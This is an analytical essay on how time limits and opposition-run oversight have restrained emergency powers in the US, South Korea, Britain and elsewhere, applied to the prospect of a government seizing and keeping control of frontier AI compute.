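Governments have declared hundreds of emergencies, and the United States has spent decades renewing powers it once called temporary. This larger record can show how well end dates and outside overseers usually work, which a few seizures cannot. In that record, an end date alone has restrained governments very little. Overseers from a rival party have restrained them more, though less reliably than their supporters hope.

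### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%. Both versions cover the same countries and years, so the estimate depends noticeably on how the researchers handled the data.

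Both percentages are relative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 4 in 100 democracies would erode in an ordinary year. At the higher estimate, 7 in 100 would erode under an emergency. A declaration of emergency is therefore, by itself, a reason to worry a little more.

A state of emergency may not itself cause the damage to democracy that follows it. Lührmann and Rooney themselves compare it to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. Riots or an economic collapse can weaken a democracy and also prompt a declaration. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil when the economy is in crisis. A leader who already intends to weaken his opponents may also welcome an emergency, and Turkey's authorities were taking over media outlets that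 criticized them well before the coup attempt. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a legal essay, considers three ways terrorism could harm a democracy and tentatively puts more weight on the growth of the security state and the corrosion of politics than on emergency powers.

This study cannot show whether the lack of an end date causes trouble or is only a symptom of it. Either would be nearly as useful for predicting trouble, but the difference matters a great deal to a legislator deciding whether an end date would prevent it.

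The COVID-19 pandemic avoids part of the problem, because the virus reached healthy democracies as well as failing ones. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared emergencies. These were difficult to judge because, as Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Pandemic backsliding*, scholars had well-established standards for democracy in normal times but not for emergencies. Still, most governments later lifted most of their restrictions, which suggests that declaring an emergency does not usually entrench a ruler. This is only mildly reassuring about AI. Lockdowns were expensive and unpopular, so governments had good reason to end them, whereas a ruler who held frontier compute would gain by keeping it.

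Counting declared emergencies also misses governments that act without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a long series of presidential orders in India as amounting to undeclared rule by decree. The American government also did not need to declare an emergency for the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic or the June 2026 export-control order.

### What emergency clauses in constitutions achieve

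About nine in ten constitutions have rules for emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and a colleague, examines 853 emergency declarations and classes 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones did. But unlawful declarations were more likely where the constitution required a second chamber of parliament to approve a declaration.

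That result may not count against outside oversight, because governments have more occasions to break a rule that is hard to satisfy and cannot violate a constitution that sets no requirements. A rule may still be useful when it is broken, because judges and voters can see from the violation that something is wrong. A count of unlawful declarations is also of little use in assessing an emergency like Turkey's, which parliament extended seven times.

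In another study, *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt found, to their surprise, that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since countries that give their leaders great powers may also have weaker public services. Still, the finding puts some burden of proof on a government that says it needs unchecked control of AI to protect the public.

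### Three American powers that were meant to expire

When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. The act ended the powers based on those emergencies and made each new one expire after a year unless the president renews it. To do so, the president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress, which does not have to vote. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979 over the American hostages in Tehran. Iran released them in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency. About 50 emergencies were in force in 2025.

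Congress can end an emergency early, but since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes, it has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, including the Senate, which his own party controlled, by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House mustered 248 votes to override him, 38 too few.

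Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in December 2005, including court orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. It then renewed them repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The powers lapsed for less than two days in 2015, and Congress renewed them only with a ban on the bulk collection.

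They lapsed again in March 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, and the Senate passed an amended version in May, both by wide margins. But an inspector general had recently found serious errors in the government's applications to wiretap a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and Trump threatened to veto the bill. The House gave up on it. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

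The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, has had an expiry date since 1950. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The date mattered most in 1953, when Congress let four of the act's seven parts expire, including the powers to requisition property and set prices and wages. The Korean War was ending, and Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, had just replaced Harry Truman.

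Congress has since kept the rest of the Defense Production Act in force, apart from two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, it extended the act to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). It then extended the act to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's February 2026 update. The next extension, to 11 December 2026, was one sentence in a government funding law, between an extension for food aid and one for fees on toxic chemicals. The Senate passed that law by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, though probably few members were thinking about the Defense Production Act when they voted.

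In early December 2026, the Defense Production Act was still in force but days from expiring. Trump had kept using it during the ten-week extension, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

Letting the Defense Production Act expire would only partly limit the government's powers. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the 2025 lapse, but existing ones continued, and agencies could arguably place new orders under them. If the government had already used such contracts to direct a company's chips to an AI project, the project might keep the chips after a lapse. Some parts of the act also have no expiry date.

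A House bill that a committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. It would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit may be weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself and can renew them every year. The bill would also no longer require Congress to approve the largest purchases and subsidies under section 303, which the Pentagon may have used to buy shares in companies.

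### What makes a limit force a decision

| | National emergencies | Patriot Act powers | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act to keep the power | The president, by sending a notice | Both houses and the president | Both houses and the president |
| What opponents need to end it | Two-thirds of each house, if the president objects | A majority of one house, or 41 senators | The same, but they may have to block a law that funds the government |
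| New evidence required | None | None, though a leak and an inspector supplied some | None |
| Record | About 50 in force in 2025 | Lapsed in 2020 | At least 53 renewals, two recent lapses |

Emergency powers are much easier to end when they expire by default than when they continue until someone ends them. Ending a national emergency against a president's wishes takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, while stopping Congress from renewing an expiring power takes 218 votes in the House or 41 senators willing to block a final vote. A time limit that the executive can extend alone is closer to a reporting duty than a restraint.

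The Defense Production Act has the stronger kind of limit on paper, but Congress weakens it by putting the renewal in a bill that has to pass. A member who wanted the act to lapse in September would have had to vote against funding the government. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that a short extension can give members more time to consider changes, while a long one saves them work. The recent run of short extensions has produced a committee bill but no reform, so a shorter limit is not necessarily stricter. Whether Congress votes on the power separately probably matters more than how long each extension lasts.

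Requiring a larger majority to extend emergency powers helps only if the ruling party cannot reach that majority alone. South Africa's constitution lets the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but requires 60% of members for every later extension. Until 2019 the African National Congress held more than 60% of the seats, so it could have approved later extensions without opposition votes. During COVID-19, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the measures a month at a time, and they lasted for more than two years. Strict rules for one power can lead a government to use another with looser rules, which is a good reason to apply the time-limit test to every power that could be used to control compute.

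None of the three American laws requires the government to prove that the danger persists. American wiretap law shows how Congress could require it. A judge's order lasts at most 30 days, and investigators who want more time must report what they have learned so far or explain why they have learned nothing. Judges refuse very few applications, so the requirement doesn't guarantee restraint, but it creates a record that others can check later. Congress could similarly require an agency that wanted to keep control of a seized cluster to show which models it had tested and what danger remained, and to let outside scientists repeat the tests.

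### Parties as checks on power

A rule about who must act assumes that those people want to act. James Madison expected members of Congress to resist a president to defend their institution's powers. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties broke this mechanism almost from the start. Voters judge members of Congress largely by party, so members of the president's party gain when he succeeds, lose when he is embarrassed, and have little to gain from defending Congress as such. On this view, the branches check each other when different parties hold them and mostly cooperate when one party holds both. Levinson and Pildes were therefore interested in giving the minority party its own rights to investigate, as some European parliaments do.

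Congress's two responses to Trump's emergencies fit the argument fairly well. In 2019, 12 Republican senators voted to end the border emergency, but 41 voted against ending it. In March 2025, the Republican majority in the House faced votes on ending the emergencies used to justify new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The law sets deadlines for such votes in calendar days, so the majority adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day.

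President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demanded it. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 members had got past police and soldiers and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. Opposition parties held a majority and had enough votes to pass the motion alone, but 18 members of Yoon's party also voted for it.

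Studies disagree about whether Congress investigates the executive more under divided government. In *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz found that the House investigated the executive more, and for longer, when the opposing party controlled the chamber. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) had counted only heavily publicised investigations, and found them about as common when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Perhaps a serious scandal forces any Congress to investigate, while routine supervision depends on whether the majority wants to find something. An AI project would need routine supervision, because misuse inside a data centre might never become a public scandal.

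In the American seizures, resistance did not always come from the rival party. Members of Woodrow Wilson's own party helped reject the Navy's radio monopoly. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy always included members of the opposition, but rarely anyone who doubted the programme. A rival party is a useful overseer only if it disagrees about something relevant, and two parties that both fear China might disagree very little about AI.

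### Committees that the opposition chairs

An opposition without a majority can still run an investigation if the rules give it the chair. In Britain an opposition MP chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether the government spent money well rather than whether its policies were wise. The government's supporters can normally still outvote the chair. Much of the committee's strength comes from the National Audit Office, whose staff do the detailed work. The prime minister needs the chair's agreement to nominate the head of that office, who serves a single ten-year term and whom the government cannot dismiss. Viktor Orbán filled Hungary's audit office with his own people, so the appointment rule probably matters as much as the chair.

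There is little good evidence on how much such committees restrain a government. Comparative studies have relied on surveys of the committees' own members and staff, and governments that let an opponent run an inquiry may be those that least need restraint. In India, an opposition member has chaired the public accounts committee since 1967, but this prevented neither Indira Gandhi's emergency in 1975 nor the recent rule by decree that the Israel Democracy Institute describes. A committee that tracks spending may also miss the abuse of an AI model the government has already paid for.

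### Who will enforce the date

All these arrangements work only if the people who must enforce a limit can still do so when the time runs out. Holding the steel mills did not make Truman harder for a court to overrule, and would not have done so after a year. A government with exclusive use of frontier AI could spend that year finding out which legislators it could pressure, replacing officials who might refuse orders, or breaking into its rivals' computers.

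The right length for a time limit therefore depends on how fast the advantage grows. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks AI could make three years' progress in four months. If it did, the 21 months that Congress allowed for the railways would be far too long. Even a one-year limit would contain three such periods, although the pace might well not last.

South Korea's assembly was able to vote to lift martial law partly because people were slow to obey the president. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag members out of the building. If the forces outside had been machines that obeyed the president, the members might never have reached their seats to vote, even under the same constitutional rule.

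One response is to use chips that run only while several independent parties, including the opposition or another state, keep renewing a licence. On the end date, the overseers could withhold their approval instead of sending someone to take back a data centre, much as a law can expire unless Congress renews it. The lock would have to withstand an owner who holds the chips and has months to try to remove it, and it would not stop anyone from using weights already copied to chips without a lock.
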